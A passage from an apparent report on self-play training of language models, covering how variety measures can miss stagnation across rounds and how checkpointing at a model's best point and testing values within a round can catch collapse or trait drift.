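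Measures of variety should compare rounds and cover more than wording. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's penalty for repetition within a batch kept falling, which looked like progress, while R-Zero's questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of self-play problems stagnated early and that standard measures of wording did not detect the stagnation.

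Checks at the end of each round can come too late. In Lin's 20-step rounds, the collapse typically began around step 17. Lin got better results by saving the model at its best point, starting the next round from that copy, and ending that round three steps after the previous peak. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average success rate at the end of ten rounds from about 12 to 22 percent, although only three runs used the rule. A developer could apply the same idea to values by testing them at several points within a round and saving the model each time, so that they can return to an earlier copy if a trait has moved too far.
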